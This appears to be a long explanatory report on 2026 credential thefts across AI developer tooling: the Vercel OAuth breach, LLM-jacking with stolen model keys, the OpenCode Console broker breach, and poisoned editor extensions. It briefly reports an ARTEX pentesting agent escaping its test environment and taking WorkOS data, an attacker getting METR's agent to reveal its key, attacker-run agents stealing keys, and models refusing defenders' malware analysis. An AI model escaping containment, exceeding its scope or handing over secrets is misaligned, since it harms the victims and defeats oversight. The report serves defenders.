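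In March 2026 Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS environment. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, notified one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the environment and the whole consumer product. Context.ai did not recognise until 19 April, after Vercel had shared what it knew, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens. Shutting down the servers ended the intrusion at Context.ai, but it could not disable any bearer tokens the intruder had already copied.

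A security executive quoted in Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026) said the suite's browser extension had left the Chrome store on 27 March, and found the date suspicious. The date also fits Context.ai's account that it shut the product down that month.

Vercel (2026) describes the rest of the path. The attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account and from there gained access to the employee's Vercel account. The attacker then moved into a Vercel environment and on through other systems, listing and decrypting customers' environment variables. Vercel has not explained how the attacker got from the Google account to the Vercel account. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) suggests three possibilities: a shared login system, credentials found in the employee's email or files, or another tool connected to the same account.

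The environment variables held the customers' own secrets, such as database passwords and API keys for other services. Vercel let customers mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevented anyone from reading its value afterwards. The attacker decrypted variables without this mark, which Vercel calls "non-sensitive". Trend Micro says the mark was off by default at the time, so even a database password counted as non-sensitive unless the customer had marked it.

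Trend Micro writes that Vercel did not encrypt these variables at rest, meaning in storage. But Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, says the company encrypted all customer variables at rest, and Vercel's bulletin describes the attacker decrypting them. Vercel's version is better supported. Encryption at rest helps against a thief who copies the storage, but not against an intruder working through a system that decrypts the values on request.

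#### When it began and how far it spread

Trend Micro originally dated the first compromise to June 2024, which would have meant the attackers went unnoticed for 22 months. On 21 April 2026 it corrected the date to February 2026, which reduced that period to about two months. The earlier date cannot be right for the suite's tokens, because Context.ai did not release the suite until June 2025.

The February date comes from the security firm Hudson Rock, which traced the breach to an infostealer, malware that copies saved passwords and login tokens, on a Context.ai employee's computer. The employee had reportedly picked it up while downloading cheats for the game Roblox. In its statement, Context.ai does not mention malware and dates only the AWS intrusion, to March. March is therefore the earliest date the company has confirmed, though Hudson Rock's finding of a February infection is a plausible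 account of how the attackers got in.

Vercel first reported that a "limited subset" of customers had lost variables. It later found a small number of other accounts affected by the same incident, and a few more with signs of compromise that appeared to have begun elsewhere. It has not published a total. Vercel confirmed with GitHub, Microsoft and others that the attackers had not tampered with the software packages it publishes, which many other companies build into their own products. It closed the incident on 16 October 2026.

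Even a few accounts can contain many credentials. Trend Micro estimates that a Vercel project commonly has 10 to 30 environment variables, so a company with 50 projects could have 500 to 1,500. These are estimates of ordinary use, not counts from the breach, and some of the variables will be harmless settings. Vercel told customers to replace their secrets before deleting a project or an account, because the stolen secrets might still open their other systems after the deletion.

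One customer reported that OpenAI warned him on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's announcement, that his API key had leaked. He said he had stored the key only in Vercel. Trend Micro treats this as a single unconfirmed report. It suggests that at least one customer's secret may have leaked before Vercel told anyone to rotate theirs, but it does not prove that the key leaked in this breach or that Vercel already knew.

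Other hosting platforms store their customers' secrets in the same way. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) report in *Incident Report* that an intruder at Railway decrypted variables from at most 1.85% of customers' workspaces in October 2026.

#### Claims about the attackers

Someone using the ShinyHunters name claimed responsibility for the Vercel breach, offered data for sale and demanded $2 million. ITPro's *Everything we know about the Vercel data breach so far* quotes Larsen as saying this was probably "an imposter attempting to use an established name". Trend Micro reports that known members of the group denied involvement. The evidence linking ShinyHunters to Vercel is therefore much weaker than the evidence for Gainsight, where Google's analyst considered the connection likely.

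Rauch also said he strongly suspected that AI had made the attackers faster. He based this on their speed and their knowledge of Vercel's systems, but ordinary scripts and careful preparation could also explain both.

### Approval, visibility and damage

| | Salesloft Drift | Context.ai and Vercel |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the access | Customers that chose to connect Drift to their systems | At least one employee, signing up alone with a work account |
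| What the stolen tokens opened | Salesforce records and a few mailboxes | An employee's Google Workspace account, which led to Vercel's systems |
| Who could see the connection | The customer's administrators | Vercel's administrators, if they checked; Vercel's customers could not |
| What the vendor first missed | The theft of email tokens | The theft of any tokens |
| What limited the damage | Revocation and, at Okta, a restriction on where requests could come from | The "sensitive" setting, for customers who had used it |

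A company that connected Drift had at least one chance to ask what access the chatbot needed. Cloudflare used it to handle enquiries from website visitors, but the credential also gave access to the text of support cases. At Vercel, the access request may never have reached anyone responsible for reviewing it. An employee clicked through a consent screen of the kind Silva and colleagues criticised, and the organisation's settings allowed it.

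Vercel's customers had even less say, because they had chosen to trust Vercel with their database passwords but had no part in choosing the office software its employees tried out. A furniture company that stored the API key for its AI model on Vercel could have listed every vendor it dealt with without finding Context.ai.

The difference affected who received a warning. Drift customers appeared in Salesloft's records, and Salesforce could see which of them had connected the chatbot, so the two companies knew whom to notify. Even so, Cloudflare heard nothing until three days after Salesloft revoked the tokens, and Elastic had to find out for itself. Context.ai informed one customer in March. Vercel would not have been on its customer list, but a review of the stored tokens might have shown the employee's work address. When Vercel disclosed the breach, it published the identifier of Context.ai's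 application so that administrators elsewhere could search their Google Workspace for it. Vercel believes the compromise may have affected hundreds of users across many organisations.

These searches also depend on how long the records last. Trend Micro notes that many Google Workspace subscriptions keep OAuth activity logs for six months by default. That was enough for an intrusion of about two months, but it would not have covered the 22 months Trend Micro originally estimated.

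Okta, which sells login and identity software, was a Drift customer whose tokens the attackers stole but could not use. Its Salesforce system accepted requests only from approved internet addresses, and the attackers connected from elsewhere. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) calls this restriction the most important control in preventing a breach. Its security chief described "a short burst of attempts" to CyberScoop. Okta was also a Gainsight customer, and its *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports the same outcome there. Both posts promote standards that Okta's products support, but the claim about addresses is specific and fits Cloudflare's records of the attackers working from rented servers rather than Drift's. Cyber Daily reports that the attackers did get limited access to Salesforce data belonging to Tanium, another security company.

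At Vercel, how much of a customer's data the attackers could read depended on which environment variables the customer had marked as sensitive. Trend Micro says the attackers do not appear to have read those variables. A customer who had marked its database password but not its model provider's key would have had to replace only the key.

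## How stolen model-provider keys are used

A model provider's API key is easier for a thief to turn into money than a mailbox token. Anyone who has the key can run the provider's models at the owner's expense, while a thief with a mailbox token still has to find something valuable in the mailbox. Security researchers call this use of stolen keys LLM-jacking, after the large language models (LLMs) that most agents use. iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* defines it as stealing access to these models and reselling it, but the term also covers thieves who run the models for their own use.

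People were using stolen model-provider keys before agents were common. In 2023, Vice's *People Are Pirating GPT-4 By Scraping Exposed API Keys* described a chat-group member who was giving away access to someone else's OpenAI account, which had a $150,000 usage limit. This person claimed to have found over 1,000 working keys in public code on Replit, a site where people write programs together. The owners of those keys had published them by mistake, whereas many victims in 2026 had given their keys to vendors that then lost them.

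### What a thief gets from the key

Attackers mainly use stolen model-provider keys to run AI models at the victim's expense, which is known as LLM-jacking. Google and Mandiant investigated cases at companies in finance, retail, technology and transport during 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that attackers ran up bills of more than $100,000 in a single day at some victims, and up to $1 million before they lost access. LLM-jacking can run up these sums in hours, much faster than cryptocurrency mining, which criminals have long done on other people's servers.

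A company can be a victim even if it doesn't use AI. In several of Mandiant's cases, AI services were off in the company's cloud account, and the attackers used a stolen cloud credential to turn them on.

A stolen key also hides who is using it. The provider's records show the account that owns the key, so a request for help with malware would appear to come from the furniture company. The provider can see the request's IP address, but agents often run on rented servers, so an unfamiliar address is weak evidence of theft.

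In October 2026, Amazon found attackers who depended on stolen model-provider keys. Their AI agents looked for exposed AI applications, copied the keys inside, tested them and added the working ones to a shared pool. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, the agents then used the pooled keys to pay for the model requests they needed to find more. Amazon learned this from working notes that the agents accidentally sent to decoy servers, and it could not confirm every theft the notes describe.

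Some keys also give access to stored data. Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked secrets, found 2,863 working Google Cloud keys in the code of public websites. When a project's owner switched on Gemini, Google's AI model, the project's existing keys automatically gained access to it. The News International's *Thousands of Google accounts could be misused by hackers* reports that an attacker could then read uploaded files and cached content and run up charges. It is unclear whether anyone did, and Google says it now detects and blocks leaked keys that try to reach Gemini. A key can therefore gain access to more data after a company gives it to a vendor. A key that was harmless when the furniture company pasted it into a vendor's settings page could later expose its customers' documents.

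An owner who uses AI heavily may not notice the theft. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had a key stolen after a login fault left a researcher's application open to the internet. The attacker asked the application's AI agent for its key. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that the attacker used $600,000 of credits over three weeks, and that METR didn't notice because its own experiments also use models in large bursts. METR had received the credits free, so it got no bill that would have revealed the theft.

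### From the first test to the bill

Wiz, a Google-owned security company, traced two companies' keys that attackers had stolen through the same developer platform. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes the sequence of events.

| | First key | Second key |
|---|---|---|
| First use | One test request, within 30 minutes of the theft | One test request, within 30 minutes of the theft |
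| Start of mass use | Fourth day, after 14 to 120 calls a day | Seven days later, apparently in a resale pool |
| Size of mass use | About 800,000 calls in 30 hours | About 1.7 million calls in 13 hours |
| Calls that succeeded | About 90% | More than 1 million |

The attacker sent the test request from a home internet address and tried several organisations' keys at once. Small daily calls on the first key followed, which Wiz interprets as checks that it still worked. Google describes a similar habit in another group, whose test requests were too small to set off the victims' alarms.

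The pause before mass use gives the key's owner several days to revoke it, if someone tells them about the breach. After the Drift thefts, Cloudflare's notice went out to its customers 16 days after the export. With the same delay, a notice would have reached both of these companies too late. The second key had restrictions, which may explain why many of its calls failed, but over a million still went through.

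Wiz values the combined usage at more than $100,000 at list prices, or roughly six cents per successful call. A different victim in Google's research lost nearly $1 million to just over 500,000 calls, or almost $2 each. The price of a call depends on the model and the amount of text, so an alarm that only counts requests can miss an expensive theft.

### Who uses the stolen access

Google found that the people who steal keys are often not the ones who sell access to them. The sellers run services that Google calls LLM Mixers, which combine stolen access from many victims and offer it to subscribers. One mixer, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models. A comparable legitimate subscription costs between $100 and $250, and Google thinks Jet Night could make a profit only with stolen keys. Jet Night's supplier made the 500,000 calls that cost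 one victim nearly $1 million. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims found the thefts and revoked their keys.

Some victims suspect a different use, distillation. As TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* explains, a developer sends a large model a great many questions and trains a smaller model to imitate the answers. Stolen keys would let the developer ask the questions for free and spread them over many accounts, so that no single account would show the whole pattern.

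The evidence for resale is much stronger than for distillation. Google can cite a price list, a supplier and service outages as evidence of resale. Railway, the hosting platform breached in October, thinks somebody resold its customers' keys for distillation, but presents this as a theory. A large bill does not show whether a subscriber was distilling a model or writing software, because both can involve thousands of long requests and can come through the same reseller.

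### The OpenCode Console breach

A company called Anomaly maintains OpenCode, an open-source AI agent for software developers that runs on the developer's own machine. Anomaly also runs OpenCode Console, a hosted web service that lets a team share access to AI models. On 16 October 2026, attackers got into an old part of the Console that stored some customers' keys.

Infosecurity Magazine describes how the Console worked as a credential broker:

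1. A workspace administrator saves the team's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or another provider in the Console.
2. A team member sends a request for a model through the Console.
3. The Console adds the workspace's stored key to the request and passes it to the provider.
4. The provider accepts the key, answers, and charges the account that owns it. The team member never sees the key.

The third step requires the Console to have the actual key, because the model provider accepts nothing else. A broker therefore can't store only a scrambled, hard-to-reverse version of each key, as a website can with passwords. Even if the broker encrypts its stored keys, some part of its system must be able to decrypt them whenever a request comes in.

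OpenCode told affected customers by email on 17 October that the attackers had reached "a legacy system that we were in the process of decommissioning" and that keys saved in customers' workspaces "may have been exposed". Retiring a system reduces risk only once its copy of the data is deleted or the secrets in it no longer work. The keys in OpenCode's old system still worked, and customers had no way to see that they were stored there.

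#### How many users, and how much money

OpenCode says the breach affected 1.4% of Console users, all of whom had linked outside providers. It has not published the number of accounts or keys affected. That number can't be calculated from the roughly 13 million monthly users the company's chief executive claimed in July, because that figure is not a count of Console users. The percentage may also understate the breach's effect on users who had saved a provider's key. Console users who had never saved one had nothing for the attackers to take, so if there were any such users, the share affected among those with keys must be higher than 1.4%.

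Clubic's *OpenCode piraté, des clés API exposées* relays three reports of losses from users: about $450 across OpenAI and Anthropic, over $700 at OpenAI, and $1,700. Nobody has published a total. These sums are much smaller than the bills in Google's research, but some of the victims were individual developers paying for their own usage.

Anthropic and Google blocked the keys they thought the attackers had, according to UA.News' *Incident at OpenCode Console affected 1.4% of users*. OpenAI returned the credits the attackers had used, and OpenCode said it was reimbursing customers for unauthorised charges.

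Customers who did not receive this help had to disable their keys at the provider. Clubic points out that deleting a key from the Console does not disable it at OpenAI or Anthropic.

#### What OpenCode has not explained

Dax Raad, a co-founder of Anomaly, said the breach involved only the Console, so keys kept only in the local agent were not affected. A developer who had saved the same key in both places was still exposed.

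OpenCode has not said how the attackers got in or how long they had access. It called the incident "a large-scale distillation attack" without explaining how it worked, and experts who spoke to TechCrunch doubted the description. The users' bills are evidence that somebody spent money on their accounts, but not that anyone trained a model on the answers.

Raad also said the attackers kept trying to get into OpenCode's systems for 48 hours. His team used AI agents to investigate, but the models sometimes refused to analyse malicious code because it triggered their safety filters. OpenCode later joined an OpenAI programme that gives verified defenders access to models that refuse less often.

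### Other platforms that lost customers' keys

OpenCode was one of many affected platforms. By early November 2026, Wiz had counted at least 14 developer platforms that had reported security incidents since the start of October. It found no flaw common to them all and too little evidence to blame a single group. Many of the incidents targeted customers' environment variables, as in the Vercel incident in the spring.

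The clearest sign that attackers wanted AI keys in particular comes from Railway's database logs. The intruder searched for variables whose names matched AI providers, and favoured customers who had stored many variables. The intruder, or whoever received the keys, ran up an estimated $740,000 in AI usage. Railway reported that Amazon and Google had begun refunding customers under their fraud policies, that OpenAI was reviewing claims one at a time, and that OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, was refusing refunds under its terms of service. Railway promised to cover what the providers did not refund.

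#### Northflank

Northflank, which runs its customers' applications and databases, said on 30 October that users had reported unauthorised use of AI keys stored on its platform. Wiz warned the company at 11:43 UTC that day, and by 13:58 Northflank was telling customers to assume that attackers had decrypted all their environment variables. TrustList's *Northflank tells every customer to rotate secrets after a breach* takes these times from the company's status page.

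Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026) reports that Northflank had not said how the attackers got in or how many customers they affected. Northflank's instruction to assume the worst is therefore a precaution, not proof that every variable was stolen. Customers have about the same amount of work to do either way, because a copied key looks no different from one the attackers missed. menow.fr's *Des clés API d’IA utilisées sans autorisation* adds that the two large bills Wiz traced should not be read as Northflank customers' losses.

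#### Trigger.dev

Trigger.dev runs background tasks and AI agents for software developers. In *Security Disclosure*, Allam (2026), the company's chief technology officer, announced on 1 November that an attacker had gained access to environment variables belonging to "a subset of organizations". Allam wrote that Trigger.dev had blocked the attack method and emailed the owners of the affected accounts. In the statement, Allam did not say how many organisations were affected, which kinds of secret the variables held, or whether anyone used them.

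#### WorkOS

The WorkOS breach belongs in a different group, although news reports often list it with the others. WorkOS, which provides software services to developers, lost data from an internal sales application between 25 and 30 October. The intruder was an AI agent running ARTEX, an open-source tool that tests security by attacking systems. A researcher evaluating the tool told WorkOS that the agent had escaped its test environment.

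menow.fr's *Un agent IA a accédé aux données de WorkOS* lists what the agent took: business contacts, account histories, summaries of conversations with customers, and usage data. None of these is a credential. WorkOS says the incident went no further than its sales and support systems, as Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) reports. WorkOS did replace the credentials that linked the application to other services, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months*, but those were its own. Summaries of support conversations can contain secrets that customers have sent, as Cloudflare found in its own support cases, though WorkOS has not reported finding any.

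### The trade-off in a credential broker

The OpenCode breach does not prove that teams should go back to sharing keys directly, because a broker reduces the number of copies each company has to protect. Suppose the furniture company has ten developers who use three model providers. Without a broker, each developer may keep all three keys on a laptop, so the company has thirty copies to protect. A broker keeps the three keys in one store, but if a thousand such companies use the same broker, that store contains 3,000 keys.

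| What goes wrong | Every developer has the keys | A broker holds the keys |
|---|---|---|
| A developer leaves | The company must replace every key she had | The company closes her account at the broker |
| Malware copies a laptop's files | The thief gets keys that work anywhere | The thief may get a login to the broker, which the company can cancel |
| Someone tricks an agent into revealing its secrets | The agent may reveal a provider's key | The agent has no provider's key to reveal |
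| An intruder gets into the broker | The keys are safe, as the broker never had them | The intruder may get the keys of every customer |

The third row describes METR's loss. Even with a broker, an attacker might get the agent to send requests through it while the connection lasts.

The broker reduces the harm from common accidents but makes a rare break-in much worse. Seemant Sehgal, whose company BreachLock sells security testing, said of OpenCode that a tool holding keys for three providers gives an intruder "immediate billing access" to all three (Global Security Mag, 2026). A customer that had saved all its keys in the Console could not confidently switch to a second provider, because that provider's key might have been stolen too.

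Brokers that hold keys for other kinds of service carry the same risk. Composio, which connects AI agents to outside applications, found an intruder in some of its internal systems in May 2026. Composio (2026) states that it deleted every customer API key for its own service created before 11 p.m. on 22 May, and customers had to create new ones before their agents could work again. Mintlify, which hosts software documentation, switched off the features that relied on Composio, revoked its own credentials there, and "attempted to revoke all customer credentials associated with this vendor". For Mintlify's customers, the break-in was at their vendor's vendor, as the Context.ai theft was for Vercel's customers.

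A company can avoid a shared store by running the broker itself. One widely used broker is LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from a company's applications to different model providers. A theft from one company's gateway does not expose other companies' keys, but it can expose the keys for all the providers that company uses. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* notes that the gateway may also have access to cloud accounts and internal tools. Microsoft (2026) reports attacks on a LiteLLM gateway and two other types of AI system, and likewise explains that these systems concentrate credentials and access in one place.

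Self-hosting also makes the company responsible for security work that a vendor would otherwise do. The attackers in Amazon's investigation prioritized gateways that could hold keys for several providers, according to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms*. They tried default administrator passwords, half-finished installations and flaws the software's makers had already disclosed. In one intrusion that Google and Mandiant describe, an attacker used a flaw in LiteLLM to turn an ordinary access key into an administrator key.

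The choice between a hosted broker and a self-run gateway depends on who can better protect the stored keys. A small firm with nobody to install updates is probably safer with a competent hosted broker, even though the broker is a more tempting target. A firm with a capable security team has more reason to run its own gateway, which a breach at a hosted broker wouldn't expose. Either firm can reduce the damage from a breach by giving the broker or gateway a separate key for each project, with a spending cap where the provider offers one.

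## Developer tools that run with the developer's credentials

A company that runs its own gateway keeps its model keys off a hosted broker's servers, but it still installs third-party software. Its developers install much more, including code editor extensions, software packages, and command-line tools for their coding agents. All of this code runs on the company's own machines, so an attacker who alters it can read the company's keys wherever the developer keeps them, without having to break into a vendor's servers.

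The editor extension in OWASP's example runs with the developer's credentials, which give it wider access than most OAuth tokens do. A scope limits what the furniture company's mailbox token can do, but extensions for Visual Studio Code (VS Code) have access to everything on the developer's machine, including cloud keys and SSH keys, as Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security points out in Help Net Security's *TeamPCP breached GitHub's internal codebase via poisoned VS Code extension* (2026). Suppose the furniture company's developer keeps an AWS key in a settings file and installs an extension that tidies her code. The extension can read the key, although nobody at the company decided to give its publisher access to AWS. If she also uses a coding agent, the extension can read the agent's model key and any passwords stored for its MCP servers.

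### From one publisher to many machines

1. Attackers get a credential that lets them release new versions of a tool. It may be a publishing token, which a marketplace issues to the tool's maker for uploads, or an account that can start the maker's release process.
2. They add malicious code and upload the result as the tool's next version. The name, the publisher and the normal features stay the same.
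3. Editors with automatic updates switched on fetch the new version, and nobody has to approve it.
4. The code runs when the editor loads it. It searches the files where developers usually keep keys, copies environment variables, and asks other programs on the machine for the tokens they hold.
5. It sends everything to the attackers. If one of the stolen credentials belongs to the maker of another tool, the attackers can poison that tool next.

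Another Aikido researcher, quoted in The Hacker News' *GitHub Internal Repositories Breached via Malicious Nx Console VS Code Extension* (2026), says automatic updates give an attacker "a direct push channel into every machine running that extension". He adds that editors turn them on by default because most developers never update anything by hand, and many would otherwise keep running old versions with known flaws.

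### Publishing tokens left inside extensions

Wiz found in 2025 that many publishers had been exposing their tokens in their extensions, which are compressed files that anyone can download and unzip. Wiz's *Dismantling a Critical Supply Chain Risk in VSCode Extension Marketplaces* describes the search, which began as a hunt for malicious extensions. Wiz searched for secrets in extensions from Microsoft's Visual Studio Marketplace and from Open VSX, a registry run by the non-profit Eclipse Foundation and used by other editors such as Cursor. It counted only the secrets it had validated.

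Wiz found more than 550 secrets of 67 types in over 500 extensions. They included database passwords and keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS, which put the publishers' own accounts at risk. More than 100 were publishing tokens for Microsoft's marketplace, which together gave control of extensions with over 85,000 installs. More than 30 others were Open VSX tokens, for extensions with over 100,000 installs. Wiz puts the combined total at only 150,000 installs, presumably because the two groups overlap.

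Most of the leaks came from hidden files that publishers had included by mistake, especially .env files, which hold a program's settings and often its passwords. Over the year Wiz also saw more secrets in the settings files of AI tools, including mcp.json, which lists an agent's MCP servers. The true number is probably higher, because secrets without a recognisable format are harder to find.

Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) confirms that attackers used some of the leaked tokens to publish malicious extensions in a campaign known as GlassWorm. Koi Security, which reported the campaign, called the malware a self-propagating worm and counted 35,800 downloads. The foundation replies that the malware stole credentials but did not spread by itself, and that bots inflated the download count. The foundation has an interest in making the incident look small, but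 it does not dispute how the attackers got in.

Microsoft closed Wiz's report on 1 May 2025 and reopened it twelve days later, after Wiz asked for better controls. It then revoked every leaked token for its marketplace, began checking extensions for secrets, and scanned those already published. Open VSX revoked the exposed tokens it knew of, gave new ones a recognisable prefix so that scanners could find them, and announced shorter default lifetimes. Wiz's data supports shorter lifetimes, since many Microsoft tokens leaked in 2023 had expired, while Open VSX tokens leaked in the same places sometimes still worked.

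### The Nx Console compromise

None of these changes protected the credential that attackers used against Nx Console in May 2026. Nx Console is an extension for managing software projects, with 2.2 million installs. According to Hsu's *Postmortem*, the Nx team's own account, the attack began with a different project.

On 11 May, attackers published malicious versions of 42 packages belonging to TanStack, an open-source project. An Nx contributor installed one of them 77 minutes after its release, during routine work on an outside project. The package copied the OAuth token that GitHub's command-line tool had saved on the contributor's machine, and within about a minute the attackers were using the token on GitHub.

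The outside project had a rule against installing packages less than seven days old, which would have blocked this one. But it specified an old version of its package manager, the program that fetches packages, and that version ignored the rule without a warning. When TanStack's compromise became public a few hours later, Nx found its own repositories clear and did not realise it was affected.

A week later the attackers released version 18.95.0 of Nx Console in the contributor's name.

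| 18 May 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:30 | Microsoft's marketplace registers the upload, which passes its automated checks; Open VSX starts its own scan |
| 12:33 | Open VSX finishes the scan and publishes the version |
| 12:36 | A maintainer at Nx receives Microsoft's routine email about a new release and isn't expecting one |
| 12:47 | The maintainer withdraws the version from Microsoft's marketplace, which registers the change a minute later |
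| 13:09 | Open VSX removes its copy |

The often-quoted 18 minutes run from the upload to the moment Microsoft's marketplace registered the withdrawal. Some reports say 11 minutes because they start counting at the email. Neither figure covers Open VSX, which served the extension for 36 minutes. Open VSX doesn't email publishers about new releases, and the maintainer thought of checking it only after dealing with Microsoft's marketplace.

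Any core contributor could release the Nx Console extension without a second person's approval, although Nx already required that approval for its main products. Hsu does not fully explain how the attackers signed in on 18 May, since the last use of the stolen token in Nx's logs was two days earlier.

Something similar had happened to Nx in August 2025, when attackers stole a token for publishing its packages on npm, the main public store of JavaScript packages. StepSecurity, a company that protects software build systems, reports that npm then switched off token-based publishing for Nx. Its replacement, Trusted Publisher, ties releases to an approved build process, so there is no long-lived token to steal. This helps, but the attackers who compromised TanStack took over its build process and published malicious packages through the same kind of arrangement.

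#### What the extension collected

According to Hsu, the malicious code searched for:

- SSH keys, .env files and saved settings for Google Cloud and Docker
- npm publishing tokens
- AWS credentials and the contents of AWS's store for secrets
- GitHub tokens in files, in environment variables and in the memory of running programs
- passwords in 1Password, if the developer had an open command-line session

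A password manager protects stored secrets from someone who copies the disk, but much less from code that runs under the developer's login while the manager is unlocked. The Hacker News also lists settings for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, among the targets, though Hsu does not. It quotes a researcher at OX Security who found that the attackers had disguised the opening command as a routine MCP setup task. Developers who work with agents see such tasks often and have little reason to question one.

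Nobody has established how many developers ran this code. Microsoft counted 28 installs, Open VSX counted 41 downloads, and Nx's telemetry recorded about 6,000 activations. One machine can activate an extension several times, so 6,000 may overstate the number of developers. But Hsu suspects that Microsoft's figure leaves out updates, in which case it would miss most of the victims, because the attack spread through updates. Nx's maintainers said publicly that they believed the attack had affected thousands of users, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub, Grafana Labs breaches traced back to TanStack supply chain compromise* (2026).

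#### The breach at GitHub

One of those users worked at GitHub. GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) confirms that on 18 May the company detected a compromised employee device "involving a poisoned VS Code extension". The attackers claimed to have copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories, which GitHub called "directionally consistent" with its own findings. The post does not name the extension, but Help Net Security reports that Alexis Wales, GitHub's security chief, publicly identified it as Nx Console. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) also links the incident to Nx Console.

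GitHub found no evidence that the attackers had reached customers' own repositories, but some of the internal repositories contained excerpts from support conversations. The Drift attackers had searched the same kind of text for passwords. GitHub replaced its most important secrets within two days. It later replaced the signing key for GitHub Enterprise Server, a version of its product that customers run themselves. These customers use the key to check that updates are genuine, so they had to install the new one before they could upgrade, even if they had never used Nx Console.

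The GitHub employee probably had far more access than the average Nx Console user, so the breach shows how bad one infection can be rather than what usually happens. GitHub also did not say in its May statements which of the employee's credentials gave access to the repositories.

The TanStack attack reached other companies directly. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, detected it on 11 May and quickly replaced many of its GitHub tokens, but missed one, which the attackers used to copy the company's code.

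### A compromised package for connecting agents to models

The LiteLLM gateway suffered a similar attack in March 2026. LiteLLM's *Security Update* confirms that on 24 March attackers published two malicious versions of its Python package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, and that both were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them.

The attackers uploaded the versions directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's normal release process. LiteLLM suspects that they used a maintainer's account and got the credentials through Trivy, a previously compromised security scanner that ran in LiteLLM's build system.

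The malicious code collected environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, and sent them to models.litellm.cloud, a lookalike domain that LiteLLM doesn't own. On a machine running the gateway, the environment variables often include the company's model-provider keys.

Some people were at risk without having chosen LiteLLM, because other software, including agent frameworks and MCP servers, depends on it and may fetch the newest version automatically. If the furniture company's developer had installed such an MCP server that morning, the malicious version could have come with it. Companies that ran the gateway from LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the software, were safe because the image specifies exact package versions. LiteLLM says users of its hosted service were also safe.

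### Scanning new versions and delaying updates

Open VSX also announced in February 2026 that from March it would hold back uploads that impersonated another extension, contained secrets or matched known malware, according to The Hacker News' *Eclipse Foundation Mandates Pre-Publish Security Checks for Open VSX Extensions* (2026). Microsoft already scanned extensions before publication, again shortly afterwards, and then periodically.

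The malicious Nx Console passed the checks at both marketplaces two months later. In August, *Fake Open VSX Extensions Harvest Private Repo and CI Data* (Mascellino, 2026) reported 77 counterfeit extensions on Open VSX, 19 of which collected details of developers' code repositories and build systems. The new checks were meant to catch impersonation, among other things. These checks may still stop cruder attempts, which would not make the news.

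Microsoft has also tried delaying updates. Since June 2026, VS Code has waited two hours before automatically installing a new extension version (GitHub, 2026). A later release that month let users and administrators change the delay. Developers quoted by InfoQ (2026) considered two hours far too short, because people often discover a compromise only after days or weeks.

For about 11 hours on 29 October, the Cursor editor's marketplace offered a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. Cursor estimated that up to 5,000 users were affected, according to Business Standard's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026). An Anthropic engineer said the attacker had used access to Cursor's marketplace, so this attack did not depend on a token stolen from the publisher.

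| | LiteLLM | Nx Console | Claude Code extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month in 2026 | March | May | October |
| Where users got it | PyPI | Microsoft's marketplace and Open VSX | Cursor's marketplace |
| Time available | About 40 minutes | 18 and 36 minutes | About 11 hours |
| Would a two-hour delay have covered it? | Yes | Yes | No |

The longest of these exposures may have done less damage than the shortest. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) reports that the tampered extension collected the names of environment variables and details of the user and machine, and tried to give the attacker remote access. The remote access failed on many machines because the code had errors and needed administrator rights. Cursor still advised affected developers to replace every credential on the device.

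Heaton (2026) argues in *An 11-hour wait would have stopped the Claude Code extension backdoor* that a longer delay before installing updates would have protected developers better than a list of approved extensions. The official Claude Code extension would have been on most such lists, and that approval would have covered the tampered version too. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends approved lists, but also advises switching off automatic updates where security matters most.

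Delaying updates works only if somebody finds the malicious version before the delay ends. At Nx, an email to the publisher raised the alarm, so it would have come just as early if every user had been waiting. A delay also holds back security fixes. VS Code's delay doesn't apply when a developer updates by hand, and OffSeq's *VS code forces 2 hour cool down for most integrations* reports that extensions from Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI are exempt. Attackers had copied GitHub's internal code weeks before the exemption took effect, and The Hacker News lists OpenAI among the companies affected by the TanStack attack. Neither company is known to have lost control of an extension, but if one did, a malicious version could reach developers without the two-hour wait.

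## Data and service that depend on a vendor

Even if every credential in the furniture company's pipeline stays safe, the support agent still sends customers' names, orders and complaints to the model provider, and an intruder on the provider's servers could read them. The provider can also stop serving the company, which would leave the agent unable to handle complaints. Rotating the API key would not help in either case.

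### Who can read a prompt

A prompt is the text a program sends to a model. Encryption protects it in transit, but the provider has to decrypt it before the model can process it. When the support agent searches the mailbox for a promised refund, the messages it finds go into the next prompt. If one of them contains a supplier's password, the provider receives that password. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* notes that providers may keep prompts for days, months or indefinitely, for purposes such as training and monitoring for abuse.

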